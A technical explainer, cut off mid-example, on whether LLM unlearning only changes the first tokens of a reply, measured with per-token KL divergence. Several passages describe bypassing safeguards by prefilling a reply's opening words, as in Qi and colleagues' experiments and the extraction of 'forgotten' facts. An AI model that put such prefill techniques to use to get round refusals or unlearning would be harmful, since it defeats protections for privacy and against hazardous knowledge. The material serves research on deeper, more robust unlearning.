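# Shallow unlearning in language models: measuring with KL divergence whether forgetting reaches past the first output tokens

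## What unlearning changes in a language model

Machine unlearning alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some part of its training data. Large language models memorise portions of the text they learn from, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual worries: social security numbers, passages from copyrighted novels, and help with biological weapons. European and Californian privacy laws also give people a right to have their personal data deleted. Retraining a large model from scratch after every request would take far too much computation, so unlearning methods modify the trained model, usually through a short round of further training.

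After a round of unlearning, the model typically stops giving the old answer. It may refuse, reply that it does not know, or name something else. It is harder to establish whether the model has lost the knowledge. The unlearning may be shallow, meaning that it changed little more than the first few words of the reply and left the model's predictions for the rest of the old answer nearly as they were. This is possible because of how a model produces a reply.

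### One token at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes the next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The software picks one token from this distribution and appends it to the text, and the model computes the next distribution from the longer text.

In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that is asked "What is the title of Stephen King's first published novel?" and answers "Stephen King's first published novel is Carrie." Only the last word states the fact, and Xu and colleagues call such a word a knowledge token. The six words before it mostly repeat the question, and a model that couldn't supply the answer could write them just as well.

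The probability of a whole reply is the probability of the first token given the question, times the probability of the second given the question and the first token, and so on. Suppose, with invented numbers and treating each word as one token, that the model gives "Stephen" a probability of 0.95 as the first token and "Carrie" a probability of 0.9 after the six earlier words. Unlearning then lowers "Stephen" to 0.01, raises "I" to 0.97, and changes nothing else. Nearly every user will see "I don't know the answer", because a reply that starts with "I" is likely to continue as a refusal. The probability of the complete old reply has fallen by a factor of 95, but the probability of "Carrie" after "Stephen King's first published novel is" remains 0.9. Anyone who can get the model past its first word, for instance by writing the start of the reply for it, can still get the title.

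### The objective

The training data for unlearning consist of a forget set, the examples whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, examples whose content it should keep. The original model is the model before unlearning, the unlearned model is the model after it, and the retrained model is trained from scratch without the forget set. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines the task as finding the output distribution closest to the retrained model's among those a method can reach.

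Matching a model retrained without the forgotten data is a stricter target than withholding the answer. A model never trained on the fact about Stephen King would not necessarily refuse the question. It might guess another title or spread its probability over many, and "Carrie" would still get some share. Driving the probability of the right answer to zero therefore goes further than retraining would. The retrained model seldom exists, though, because the reason for unlearning is to avoid the expense of retraining.

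In practice, then, most methods minimise a sum that needs no retrained model:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model moves away from the answers in the forget set. The retain loss falls as the model better preserves its performance on the retain set, and the number λ sets its weight. Without the retain loss, a model could succeed by answering "I don't know" to everything. As Zhang and colleagues point out, such a model has in a sense forgotten very well, but it is useless.

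Neither term specifies which part of an answer should change. Xu and colleagues object that the usual forget loss treats all tokens in an answer alike, although most of them carry no knowledge.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence

"Closest" needs a measure of distance between distributions, and the common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same vocabulary,

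KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) · ln( P(v) / Q(v) )

where the sum runs over every token v. Each term compares the two probabilities of one token and weights the comparison by P. The result is zero when P and Q agree on every token and positive otherwise, and it has no upper limit.

Take the position just before "Carrie" and lump all the other tokens together, so that only two outcomes remain. Let the original model give 0.9 to "Carrie" and 0.1 to everything else, and let an unlearned model give 0.5 to each. With the original model as P,

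KL = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

Had unlearning moved "Carrie" only from 0.9 to 0.88, the same sum would give about 0.002.

Per-token KL is this quantity computed between two models' next-token distributions at one position in a text. In the invented example above, where the probability of "Stephen" as the first token fell from 0.95 to 0.01, the two-outcome KL is about 4.2 at that position and zero at the position of "Carrie". Shallow unlearning should produce this pattern of a high value at the start and values near zero afterwards.

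KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. Swapping them in the worked example changes the value from 0.37 to 0.51. Published work uses both orders. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, put the original model first in their KL retain loss, while Ren and colleagues put the updated model first in theirs. KL values from two studies are comparable only if both use the same order.

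### Families of methods

Ordinary training lowers a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set instead. The loss has no upper limit. It is 0.1 when "Carrie" has probability 0.9 and 6.9 when it has probability 0.001, and training keeps raising it long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that general ability quickly dropped to zero and the output became gibberish. A retain loss helps, though not always enough. One model that Maini and colleagues trained with gradient ascent and a KL retain loss answered a question about an author's career with a phrase that turned into "running running running".

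Like gradient ascent, Zhang and colleagues' negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of the forgotten answer, but its updates shrink as that probability falls. Its loss is (2/β) · ln(1 + r^β), where r is the probability the unlearned model gives to the forgotten answer divided by the probability the original model gave it, and β is a positive constant. As r approaches zero, the loss flattens out and the example stops affecting the model. NPO becomes gradient ascent as β approaches zero.

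Refusal tuning trains the model to answer questions in the forget set with a refusal. Maini and colleagues pair each question with one of a hundred variants of "I do not know the answer" and train as usual on these pairs and the retain set, so the old answers do not appear in the loss.

Representation methods act on the vectors that each layer of the network passes to the next. The best known is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). According to Ren and colleagues, RMU pulls a chosen layer's vectors for forget-set text toward a fixed random vector and keeps that layer's vectors for retain-set text close to the original model's.

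Distillation toward an edited distribution starts from the original model's predictions, lowers the probability of the unwanted token, and trains the model to match the result. *UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lowers the token's logit, its raw score before conversion into a probability. Subtracting 3 from the logit of a token with probability 0.9 reduces that probability to about 0.31, and the other tokens gain the difference in proportion to their original probabilities. The basic version makes this edit at every position of the forget text. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) edits only the positions where the original model gave the actual token a comparatively low probability, on the grounds that names, dates and other specific content appear there. At all other positions, the target is the original distribution.

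In their survey, Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by what their designers intend. They count gradient ascent and NPO as attempts to remove knowledge. They count refusal tuning, RMU and distillation toward an edited distribution as suppression, which aims to keep the knowledge out of the output and accepts that it may remain in the model. A method's category doesn't show what the method achieves, and Ren and colleagues themselves doubt that gradient ascent removes anything.

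### Benchmarks

Four public benchmarks recur in this literature. TOFU (Maini and colleagues) has 20 question-and-answer pairs for each of 200 fictitious authors. A model first learns about all 200 through fine-tuning and then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. *RWKU* (2024) targets 200 real famous people and has 13,131 probes for the knowledge that should be gone. *MUSE* (2024) covers news and books and evaluates unlearning in six ways. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses four-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security.

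Unlearning benchmarks differ in how well they can show how far into a reply forgetting reaches. A multiple-choice question leaves almost no reply to examine. The question-and-answer part of MUSE has a similar problem, because the instructions for generating its pairs limit each answer to a phrase at most. When the whole answer is "Carrie", the knowledge token is also the first token, so a change to the start of the reply can't be distinguished from a change to the fact.

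TOFU suits the purpose better. Its answers are full sentences with the fact at the end, such as "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". It also comes with a stand-in for the retrained model. The writers it covers are fictional, so no pretraining data can mention them, and fine-tuning a base model on the retain set alone produces a model that has not been trained on the forget set. Hu and colleagues note that MUSE also supplies a retrained model and that RWKU does not.

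### Three things called shallow

The word has at least three uses in the literature, and it is easy to carry a finding from one to another without noticing.

A change to a model is shallow, in the sense that matters most here, if it mainly affects the first tokens of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) introduced this idea for models with safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests, and not for unlearned models.

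*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) defines depth as how far unlearning reaches into the model's layers, as opposed to altering only the final output. It scores depth from 0 (the knowledge is intact) to 1 (the knowledge is gone to the same degree as in a retrained model).

According to *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), unlearning leaves the neurons that carry a fact in place and trains other neurons to suppress it, so the model hides the fact without losing it. The paper calls this mechanism "shallow unlearning alignment".

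Unlearning can change a model's output past the opening tokens without erasing the fact. Suppose that newly trained neurons lower the probability of "Carrie" from 0.9 to 0.05 at its own position in the sentence. Per-token KL will be large there, but the change is shallow by Yang and colleagues' standard because the fact is still stored. Unlearning is less likely to erase the fact while changing only the opening tokens. Lee and colleagues measure KL at the tokens that state the fact, using teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the true preceding tokens at every position instead of letting it write its own. A model changed only at the first word of the reply would behave much like the original at those later positions, so it should get a low score on their measure too. A small KL at the knowledge token is therefore evidence against forgetting on almost any definition, while a large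 KL is much weaker evidence for it.

An unlearned model may still predict the forgotten fact once its reply is under way. Its ordinary output can't settle whether it does, because a model that opens with a refusal seldom reaches the place where the fact would appear. Maini and colleagues also warn of an "illusion of forgetting", in which a model that always writes its most probable token begins to answer wrongly even though the probability it assigns to the true answer has not changed. Testing for the fact therefore requires giving the model the words "Stephen King's first published novel is", measuring the probability it assigns to "Carrie", and comparing that with the probability from the original model and, where there is one, the retrained model.

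## Why training can change mainly the opening tokens

The best-known evidence that further training can change the start of a reply and little else comes from safety training rather than unlearning. In both, a developer trains a model to stop producing some unwanted text, and refusing is the easiest way for the model to do that. But safety training doesn't try to make the model forget anything, and it uses different losses, so an explanation that works for one may not work for the other.

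### The finding from safety training

Qi and colleagues compared two base models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their safety-trained versions on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. Base models have been pretrained but not trained to refuse. The safety-trained Llama began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the safety-trained Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

To test how much these stock phrases matter, Qi and colleagues began the base models' replies with one and let the models continue. GPT-4 then judged how many of the replies were harmful.

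| Words supplied at the start | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models had not been trained to refuse, but they could continue a refusal because refusals occur in ordinary text. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making a few opening words likely, since the base model can already continue from them.

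Per-token KL divergence suggests that safety training changes mainly the opening tokens. Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo (one whose safety training no longer held) write a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions. They fed these answers to the safety-trained and base models in each family with teacher forcing, and computed the KL divergence at every position, with the safety-trained model first and the base model second. In both families, the divergence was much higher over "the first few tokens", for which they set no exact cut-off, than over later ones. They concluded that most of the divergence between the safety-trained and base models is in the opening tokens.

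The scored texts were answers that the safety-trained models would almost never write themselves. The same method works for scoring a forgotten answer under an unlearned model, but the safety-training result can't be assumed to hold for unlearning, because it depends on what the training rewarded.

Qi and colleagues explain this informally by noting that the usual training doesn't specify how far into a reply the change should reach. People who write example refusals begin them at the first word, since it would be odd to write half of a harmful answer and then decline. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the other common stage, scores replies the model writes itself. Once nearly all of these replies open with a refusal, the model hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it receives no penalty for what it would have written next.

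### When the outcome is already settled

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turned the last part of that explanation into a theorem. It concerns the gradient, the quantity that determines how training adjusts each weight in the network. Let Harm be a score from 0 to 1 for a finished reply, and let h(t) be the average score of all the replies that share the same first t tokens. Position t then contributes

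E[ Cov( h(t), ∇ log P(token t | earlier tokens) ) ]

to the gradient of expected harm. The covariance measures how far the choice of token at that position goes together with a rise or fall in expected harm. If every possible next token leaves the expected score where it was, the covariance is zero and the position has no influence on training.

Young calls the earliest position at which the text so far fixes the final score the harm horizon. Past the horizon, h(t) can't change, so the gradient is exactly zero. Before it, the gradient shrinks as a position's "harm information" does, meaning the average variance in h(t) that comes from the choice of token there, and the KL divergence from the base model should shrink too. If refusing or complying in the first few words decides how harmful the reply will be, then a model that changes only those words is the best solution to the objective, and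 better optimisation or more data wouldn't extend the change to later tokens.

The theorem assumes a known, fixed harm score and averages over replies that the model itself writes, so it describes reinforcement learning better than training on fixed texts. The prediction about KL also assumes a weak penalty on harm and, in its main form, separate parameters for each position. A real transformer applies the same weights at every position. Young works through that case in an appendix and finds that an adjustment for the first token can also shift the later distributions, though in ways uncorrelated with harm. A safety-trained model could therefore have a KL well above zero deep into a harmful answer and still be no more likely to abandon it.

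For unlearning, the harm score can be replaced with a leak score, which is 1 if the reply contains "Carrie" and 0 otherwise. The horizon is early when the model refuses, because a refusal settles the score at once. But if the reply begins "Stephen King's first published novel is", the score still depends on the next word, so the horizon is at the knowledge token.

A small calculation shows what follows. Let p be the probability of "Stephen" as the first word, let q be the probability of "Carrie" after the six earlier words, and treat the words in between as certain. The expected leak is pq. If training could adjust the two logits separately, the pull on each would be

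on "Stephen": pq(1 − p)

on "Carrie": pq(1 − q)

The less probable of the two tokens gets the stronger pull. With invented values of p = 0.95 for "Stephen" and q = 0.9 for "Carrie", the pull on "Carrie" is 0.086, twice the pull on "Stephen". If the model has already learned to refuse and p has dropped to 0.01, the pull on "Carrie" falls to about 0.0009, a tenth of the pull on "Stephen", because only one sampled reply in a hundred gets as far as the title. On this reasoning, a penalty for leaking the fact doesn't lead to shallow unlearning by itself, but it does if the model has learned to refuse first.

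### When later tokens follow from earlier ones

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, start from the fact that the later words of a reply are easier to predict than the first. Given "I cannot fulfill your", almost any model will continue with "request". They define autoregressive consistency as an extreme version of this, where for any small ε, there is a position after which the base model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. They assume this holds for both the refusals and the harmful answers in the safety-training data.

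When a token is nearly certain, adjusting its logit hardly changes its probability. With two possible outcomes, the rate of change is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Lyu and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind and apply it to two standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce written refusals. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, raising the probability of a refusal relative to that of a harmful answer. In both methods, the late positions contribute little to the first update, so they stay nearly certain and continue to contribute little throughout training.

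The evidence supports only a weaker form of the assumption. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each next token. For both refusals and harmful answers, the average rose sharply after the first positions and then levelled off, but not near 1. Lyu and colleagues describe this as a soft analogue of their assumption and argue that probabilities around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text. That is true, but p(1 − p) is largest at 0.5. An average of 0.5 may well mix many near-certain tokens with some very uncertain ones. If so, the theory fits the near-certain tokens, but it gives no reason to expect late positions as a group to stop learning. The theorem about repeated updates also permits only smaller learning rates as the number of steps grows. This limits how far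 the weights can move in total, and what happens under long or aggressive training remains open.

Qi and colleagues measured gradients position by position in an experiment that reversed safety training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful instructions with harmful answers. The loss and the gradient were much larger at the first few positions of the answers than later on, and after a few updates the model's predictions had also changed most at those positions. The safety-trained model found the openings of these answers improbable and the rest comparatively easy to predict, as one would expect from Lyu and colleagues' account.

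However, there is a mismatch between the theory and the finding it is meant to explain. In supervised fine-tuning on refusals, the late positions with small gradients are in the refusal, but Qi and colleagues computed their KL curves on harmful answers. Fine-tuning on refusals includes no loss on those answers, so vanishing gradients aren't needed to explain why their later tokens change little. DPO differs because its loss includes the harmful answer as the text to avoid.

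In unlearning, whether training changes mainly the opening tokens depends on how predictable the later tokens of the forgotten answer are. The assumption that they are highly predictable is plausible for text the model can recite verbatim. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) observes that a model can reproduce a passage exactly only if it gives the true next token a high probability at many positions under teacher forcing. Even at 0.99 per token, the chance of getting through 100 tokens without an error is only 37%, so a model that recites a page of a novel must be close to certain at nearly every token.

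Factual answers are less uniform. Hu and colleagues observe that the names and dates SHRED singles out are harder to predict than the stock phrases around them, even for a model that has memorised the text. For example, "Carrie" is harder to predict than "published" is after "first". So the positions that unlearning most needs to change are among those where autoregressive consistency is weakest.

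In one unlearning experiment, confident predictions were hard to change, though the experiment did not compare early and late token positions. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which fills in blanked-out tokens instead of writing from left to right, to forget part of TOFU by reducing a KL divergence between its predictions and a target distribution. With the target second in the formula, two measures of how many forget tokens the model still held with high confidence were 35.5% and 18.8% after nine epochs (passes through the training data), and progress had flattened by the sixth. With the target first, they were 10.0% and 1.2% after four epochs.

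The order of the arguments in the KL divergence explains the difference. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 0.999 and the target probability is 0.1. With only two possible outcomes, the gradient with respect to the logit has a magnitude of about 0.009 for KL(model ‖ target) and 0.9 for KL(target ‖ model). High confidence can therefore keep a memorised token's probability from changing much under one loss but be much less of an obstacle under another. Anyone who argues that late tokens don't change because the model is confident in them has to specify the loss.

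### Incomplete learning

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, offer an explanation that would apply to almost any training on text. They argue that the loss at an early position gives a strong signal because it depends on a short stretch of preceding text, while the signal from a later position weakens as it passes through more context. They also argue that early tokens affect every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive contributions from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own. On this view, safety training starts to change the model's preferences at every position, but the signal runs out before the change is complete at the later ones.

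If the mechanism worked as described, it would apply to every unlearning method that trains on whole answers, including gradient ascent. But it is the least convincing of these accounts. Every position in a transformer passes through the same number of layers, and attention connects it directly to any earlier position, so a late token doesn't sit at the end of a longer chain of steps as it would in a recurrent network. All positions also share the same weights. To argue that early positions have parameters that late ones lack, one would need to measure gradients and separate the effect of position from that of predictability. Later tokens tend to be easier to predict, which would produce smaller gradients at later positions even if distance had no effect.

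Bach and colleagues compared the safety-trained and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B on HEx-PHI and found a KL divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and about 0.5 at late ones. The change is concentrated at the start, but 0.5 is not close to zero. With the safety-trained model first in the formula, as they had it, lowering a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 gives a divergence of about 0.51 in the two-outcome case. They also counted the tokens that the base model still favoured more than the safety-trained one did, comparing positions 0–2 with positions from 15 onward. These tokens were mostly formatting, punctuation and common words, so much of the late divergence may be stylistic. That would agree with Young's appendix, in which shared weights produce late changes unrelated to harm. Part of the difference may also come from the choice of models, because the token counts compare a Llama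 3.1 base model with a safety-trained Llama 3.

Young agrees with Bach and colleagues that ordinary safety training has less effect on later positions, but they disagree about whether more training would help. Bach and colleagues treat the learning as incomplete, so finishing it should help, and they propose a method to do so. In Young's account, the objective has no gradient past the horizon, so more of the same training can't help and only a different objective will. Which account applies to an unlearning method depends on whether its loss has any gradient at the later tokens of the forgotten answer.

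### Refusal tuning

An unlearning method's loss function partly indicates how deep its forgetting is likely to go. The predictions below come from reasoning about the losses, using the invented probabilities for "Stephen" and "Carrie", not from measuring how deep each method goes.

In refusal tuning, the model's input at the first position is the question alone, as it would be for the old answer. Raising the probability of "I" there must lower that of "Stephen", since the probabilities sum to one. At the second position the inputs differ, because the preceding word is "I" in the refusal and "Stephen" in the old answer. From there on, the training input contains no part of the old answer, so the loss has no term for the probability of "Carrie" after "Stephen King's first published novel is".

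Training on refusals could still change that probability through shared weights, for instance by weakening whatever in the network connects King with his books, but nothing in the forget loss requires this. The retain loss probably works against it, because it trains the model to complete the same kind of sentence correctly for other authors. Refusal tuning should therefore be shallow by default, because the forgotten answer isn't in the training data. This is a simpler reason than either Young's or Lyu and colleagues'. Qi and colleagues propose filling the corresponding gap in safety training by adding examples that start harmfully and then turn to a refusal.

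### RULE and its reward

Reinforcement learning could in principle do better, since a reward can penalise the fact itself. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RULE*, reward something else. Their method first fine-tunes the model on refusals to a small part of the forget set. It then samples the model's replies, scores them and trains the model toward higher scores. For a question x from the forget set and a reply y, the reward is

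r(x, y) = α · R(y) + (1 − α) · E(x, y), with α = 0.5

where R is 1 if the reply matches a refusal template and 0 otherwise, and E is 1 if the reply contains the name of the entity to be forgotten and 0 otherwise. A second set of questions replaces the entity with a permitted one, such as J. K. Rowling for Stephen King. There the model earns half the reward for not refusing and half for staying close enough to the original model's answer, which discourages it from refusing everything.

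"I'm sorry, I can't answer questions about Stephen King" could earn the full reward of 1. "Stephen King's first published novel is Carrie" earns 0.5 because it names him. Replacing "Carrie" with "Misery" also earns 0.5, so the reward is the same whether the model leaks the correct title or guesses a wrong one. By Young's theorem, a position where the choice of token has no effect on the reward receives no gradient on average.

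This holds only on average. As Xu and colleagues note, a reward for a whole reply multiplies the gradient of every token in it equally. If a sampled reply contains "Carrie" and scores below the refusals, the update lowers the probability of "Carrie" along with that of "novel" and "is". This effect cancels only once the model has also sampled replies with other titles, and at q = 0.9 those make up a tenth of the replies that get as far as a title. A short run may not include enough of them, so RULE could shift the knowledge token by accident. However, its refusal-tuning stage makes replies that name a title rare, and a KL penalty then keeps the model near its refusal-tuned state. In the usual implementations, that penalty also covers only sampled replies.

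An ablation shows that RULE depends heavily on first tuning the model to refuse. On RWKU, the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct model's answers scored 76.9 for overlap with the correct ones. Full RULE training with the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO reduced this score to 27.7, but without the refusal-tuning stage it fell only to 71.4. The original model refuses these questions so rarely that sampling produces almost no refusals to reward. In the calculation with p and q, RULE first lowers p and then reinforces the result.

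Zhang, Jin and colleagues also compared the method with others. Lower scores mean less overlap with the correct answers:

| | Fill-in-the-blank | Questions | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.6 | 70.3 | 74.7 |
| Refusal tuning alone | 77.1 | 43.0 | 51.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 64.6 | 68.5 |
| NPO | 46.6 | 39.0 | 35.3 |
| RULE (GRPO) | 28.0 | 16.8 | 38.3 |

Refusal tuning lowered the score on questions by 27 points and on fill-in-the-blank items by less than 9, while NPO lowered them by 31 and 39. A fill-in-the-blank item supplies much of the sentence around the fact, so a model that had changed only its openings might well produce the refusal-tuning results. The results could also arise because the training refusals were answers to questions and did not generalise to a new format, or because refusal tuning used about 6% of the forget data while NPO used all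 of it. RULE's low scores are also hard to interpret, because a refusal has little overlap with the correct answer whether or not the model could still complete the sentence.

### Gradient ascent and NPO

Gradient ascent uses the old answer itself as training text. With teacher forcing, the model receives "Stephen King's first published novel is" at every pass, however unlikely "Stephen" has become. The gradient on a token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is now that token's own probability. A filler word at 0.99 starts with a gradient of 0.01, and "Carrie" at 0.9 starts with 0.1. The gradient grows toward 1 as the token becomes less likely, whereas in fine-tuning on refusals it shrinks as the model improves. The argument from autoregressive consistency therefore applies to gradient ascent only at the start of training. Shallow unlearning is possible if training stops early, but the loss doesn't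 favour it. The gibberish that gradient ascent can produce suggests changes well past the opening.

NPO also has a term for every token of the old answer, with one important difference. Differentiating its loss gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by a weight,

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

where r is the same ratio of whole-answer probabilities as in the loss. The weight starts at 1, and it applies to all the tokens at once. If the probability of "Stephen" alone drops from 0.95 to 0.01, r becomes 1/95, and the training pressure on "Carrie" weakens although nothing has happened to "Carrie". How much it weakens depends on β.

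The table shows the pull on the logit of "Carrie" (q = 0.9) before training and after the probability of the opening word has collapsed, with everything else unchanged. The losses have different scales, so values are comparable only within a row.

| Objective | Before training | After "Stephen" falls to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal tuning | 0 | 0 |
| RULE's reward (on average) | 0 | 0 |
| A penalty on sampled leaks | 0.086 | 0.0009 |
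| NPO, β = 1 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.10 | 0.10 |

NPO with a large β could therefore stop at shallow unlearning if the probability of the opening tokens falls first. Which tokens fall first depends on where the original model was least certain. In a memorised passage, the model may be uncertain about the first token after the prompt and nearly certain of the rest, so early updates mostly affect the opening, and the gradient weight shrinks before the later tokens have changed. Lyu and colleagues' analysis of DPO is the closest to this case, because DPO also lowers the probability of an unwanted answer relative to its starting value. In a TOFU-style answer, the opening mostly repeats the question and is easy to predict, while the fact is harder, so the probability of the knowledge token should fall early and NPO's unlearning should go deeper. Xu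 and colleagues found the largest shifts after unlearning at knowledge tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that unlearning is generally shallow.

Distillation toward an edited distribution is more likely to change the knowledge token, because it sets a target for that token directly and keeps the target in the loss however the opening changes. It is less clear how the theorem bears on RMU, because Young explicitly excludes methods that act on internal vectors. RMU's loss covers the forget text regardless of which words open a reply, so there is no obvious reason for its effect to stop after the first few words.

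## How to measure depth with per-token KL

A loss function suggests how deep a method's forgetting might go, but confirming it takes a measurement on the trained model. The obvious one applies Qi and colleagues' per-token comparison to the unlearned and original models. It has five steps:

1. Choose questions from the forget set, each with the answer the model should lose.
2. Give both models the same question and the same answer by teacher forcing.
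3. At each position t, compute D_t, the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions.
4. Average D_t over the answers, position by position.
5. Repeat the measurement on questions and answers from the retain set.

Written out, the quantity in step 3 is

D_t = KL(unlearned ‖ original) = Σ U_t(v) · ln( U_t(v) / O_t(v) )

where U_t(v) and O_t(v) are the probabilities that the unlearned and original models give to token v at position t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In shallow unlearning, D_t is large at the opening tokens and close to its retain-set level everywhere else, including at the knowledge token.

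Lee and colleagues use teacher forcing in their layer-depth score for two reasons that also apply here. Two models that generate freely produce different replies, which can't be compared token by token. A model can also process a fixed text in a single pass, so the measurement takes little compute.

A transformer's output at one token is its prediction for the next, so the prediction for the first word of the answer comes from the last token of the prompt. Lee and colleagues therefore shift their positions back by one. Without the shift, every value would be assigned to the wrong token, and the largest value in a shallow profile would be left out of the answer.

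### A worked example

Take a question about where an author was born, with the answer "She was born in [town]", and treat each word as one token. All the probabilities are invented. At the first position, group the vocabulary into "She", "I" and everything else. The original model gives these 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the unlearned model gives them 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. Then

D_1 = 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.90) + 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.05) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.05) ≈ −0.14 + 2.60 + 0 = 2.46

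The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms the same difference would be 3.54 bits.

The original and unlearned models nearly agree at "was", "born" and "in", with a D_t of 0.02 at each token. At the last position, where the town is named, the possible tokens fall into three groups: the right town, a rival town and everything else. The original model gives these groups probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Two unlearned models that share the same opening differ at this position. The shallow one gives 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and the deeper one gives 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45.

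| Position | Shallow model | Deeper model |
|---|---|---|
| 1, "She" | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| 2 to 4, "was born in" | 0.02 each | 0.02 each |
| 5, the town | 0.04 | 1.76 |
| First token's share of the total | 96% | 57% |

The shallow model outputs the right town 80% of the time when given the words "She was born in", and the deeper model does so 10% of the time.

The first token still accounts for more than half of the deeper model's total KL. That share depends on how strongly the model has learned to refuse as well as on what it has forgotten, so the KL at the town is better evidence of how deep the forgetting goes.

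### Which text to score

If the unlearned model refuses, it would be a mistake to score its own reply instead of the forgotten answer. The reply might be "I don't know where she was born", and the original model, once given "I don't know", will continue in much the same way. D_t would therefore be high at the first word and low afterwards for both the shallow and the deeper model, and the evaluator would never score the position where they differ.

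Qi and colleagues did score a model's own replies in their fine-tuning experiment, where they sampled replies from the fine-tuned model and computed its KL divergence from the original model. That made sense there because fine-tuning had taught the model to write harmful answers, and they wanted to examine those answers.

The wording of the forgotten answer also affects the measurement. In TOFU, the original model has been fine-tuned on the sentences in the forget set, so the benchmark's answers are close to what it would write. For real people, there may be no such sentence. If the chosen answer begins with "She" but the original model would have begun "Born in Bath, she", the KL value at the opening partly reflects a difference in style. The evaluator can avoid this by having the original model write the answers and keeping those that state the fact correctly.

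Either way, the original model has to give the correct answer a substantial probability. If it gave the right town a probability of only 0.02, unlearning has almost nothing to remove, and a small D_t there would look like shallow unlearning. Lee and colleagues similarly drop an example when no layer of the original model carries measurably more of the fact than the retrained model does.

### The chain rule

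The sum of D_t over the answer is not the KL divergence between the two models. The reason also explains why the measurement uses a fixed text.

The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole replies is

KL(U ‖ O) = Σ U(y) · ln( U(y) / O(y) )

where y runs over every possible reply. As Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out, there are infinitely many replies, so nobody can expect to compute this sum exactly for neural language models. But the logarithm turns the product of next-token probabilities into a sum, so the divergence splits by position:

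KL(U ‖ O) = Σ over t of E[ KL( U(next token | y_<t) ‖ O(next token | y_<t) ) ]

This is the chain rule, where y_<t is the part of the reply before position t and E is an average over the beginnings that U, the model named first, would write.

Amini and colleagues use the rule to estimate the divergence. They sample replies from the first model, compute the exact per-token KL at every position, and average over the samples. They prove that this estimate is correct on average and never has a higher variance than the common alternative, which averages ln(U(y)/O(y)) over sampled replies. The common estimate can be negative, although the true divergence is never negative.

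In the worked example, the unlearned model begins with "She" only 5% of the time, so the whole-reply divergence KL(U ‖ O) gives the per-token KL at the town a weight of at most 0.05. The deeper model's 1.76 adds less than 0.09 to the total, and the shallow model's 0.04 adds about 0.002. Both are small next to the 2.46 from the first position, so the total is nearly the same whether the model has lost the fact or still has it. Scoring a fixed text gives the town a weight of 1, however rarely the unlearned model would reach it on its own.

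If the original model comes first in the whole-reply KL, the chain rule averages over beginnings that the original model writes, and the forgotten answer is a plausible example. But each per-token KL must then also have the original model first, and D_t has it second. The sum of D_t over a forgotten answer is therefore not a whole-reply divergence in either order. It can still serve as the denominator when comparing positions within the same text, as in the last row of the table.

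D_t also differs from the change in the true token's log-probability, which Lee and colleagues use in their score. The sign of that change shows whether the true token became more or less likely. For the shallow model, the change is ln(0.80/0.90) ≈ −0.12 at the town. D_t depends on the whole distribution and is never negative, so it can't show whether the right town's probability rose or fell. If an unlearned model raised that probability to 0.99 and split the remainder evenly, its D_t would be 0.07, higher than the shallow model's 0.04.

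### The order of the two models

For the distributions in the worked example, the order makes almost no difference. With the original model first, the values at "She" and at the town are the same to two decimals. The order matters when one model gives almost no probability to a token that the other favours. Take a third unlearned model that gives 0.001 to the right town and 0.4995 each to the rival and everything else:

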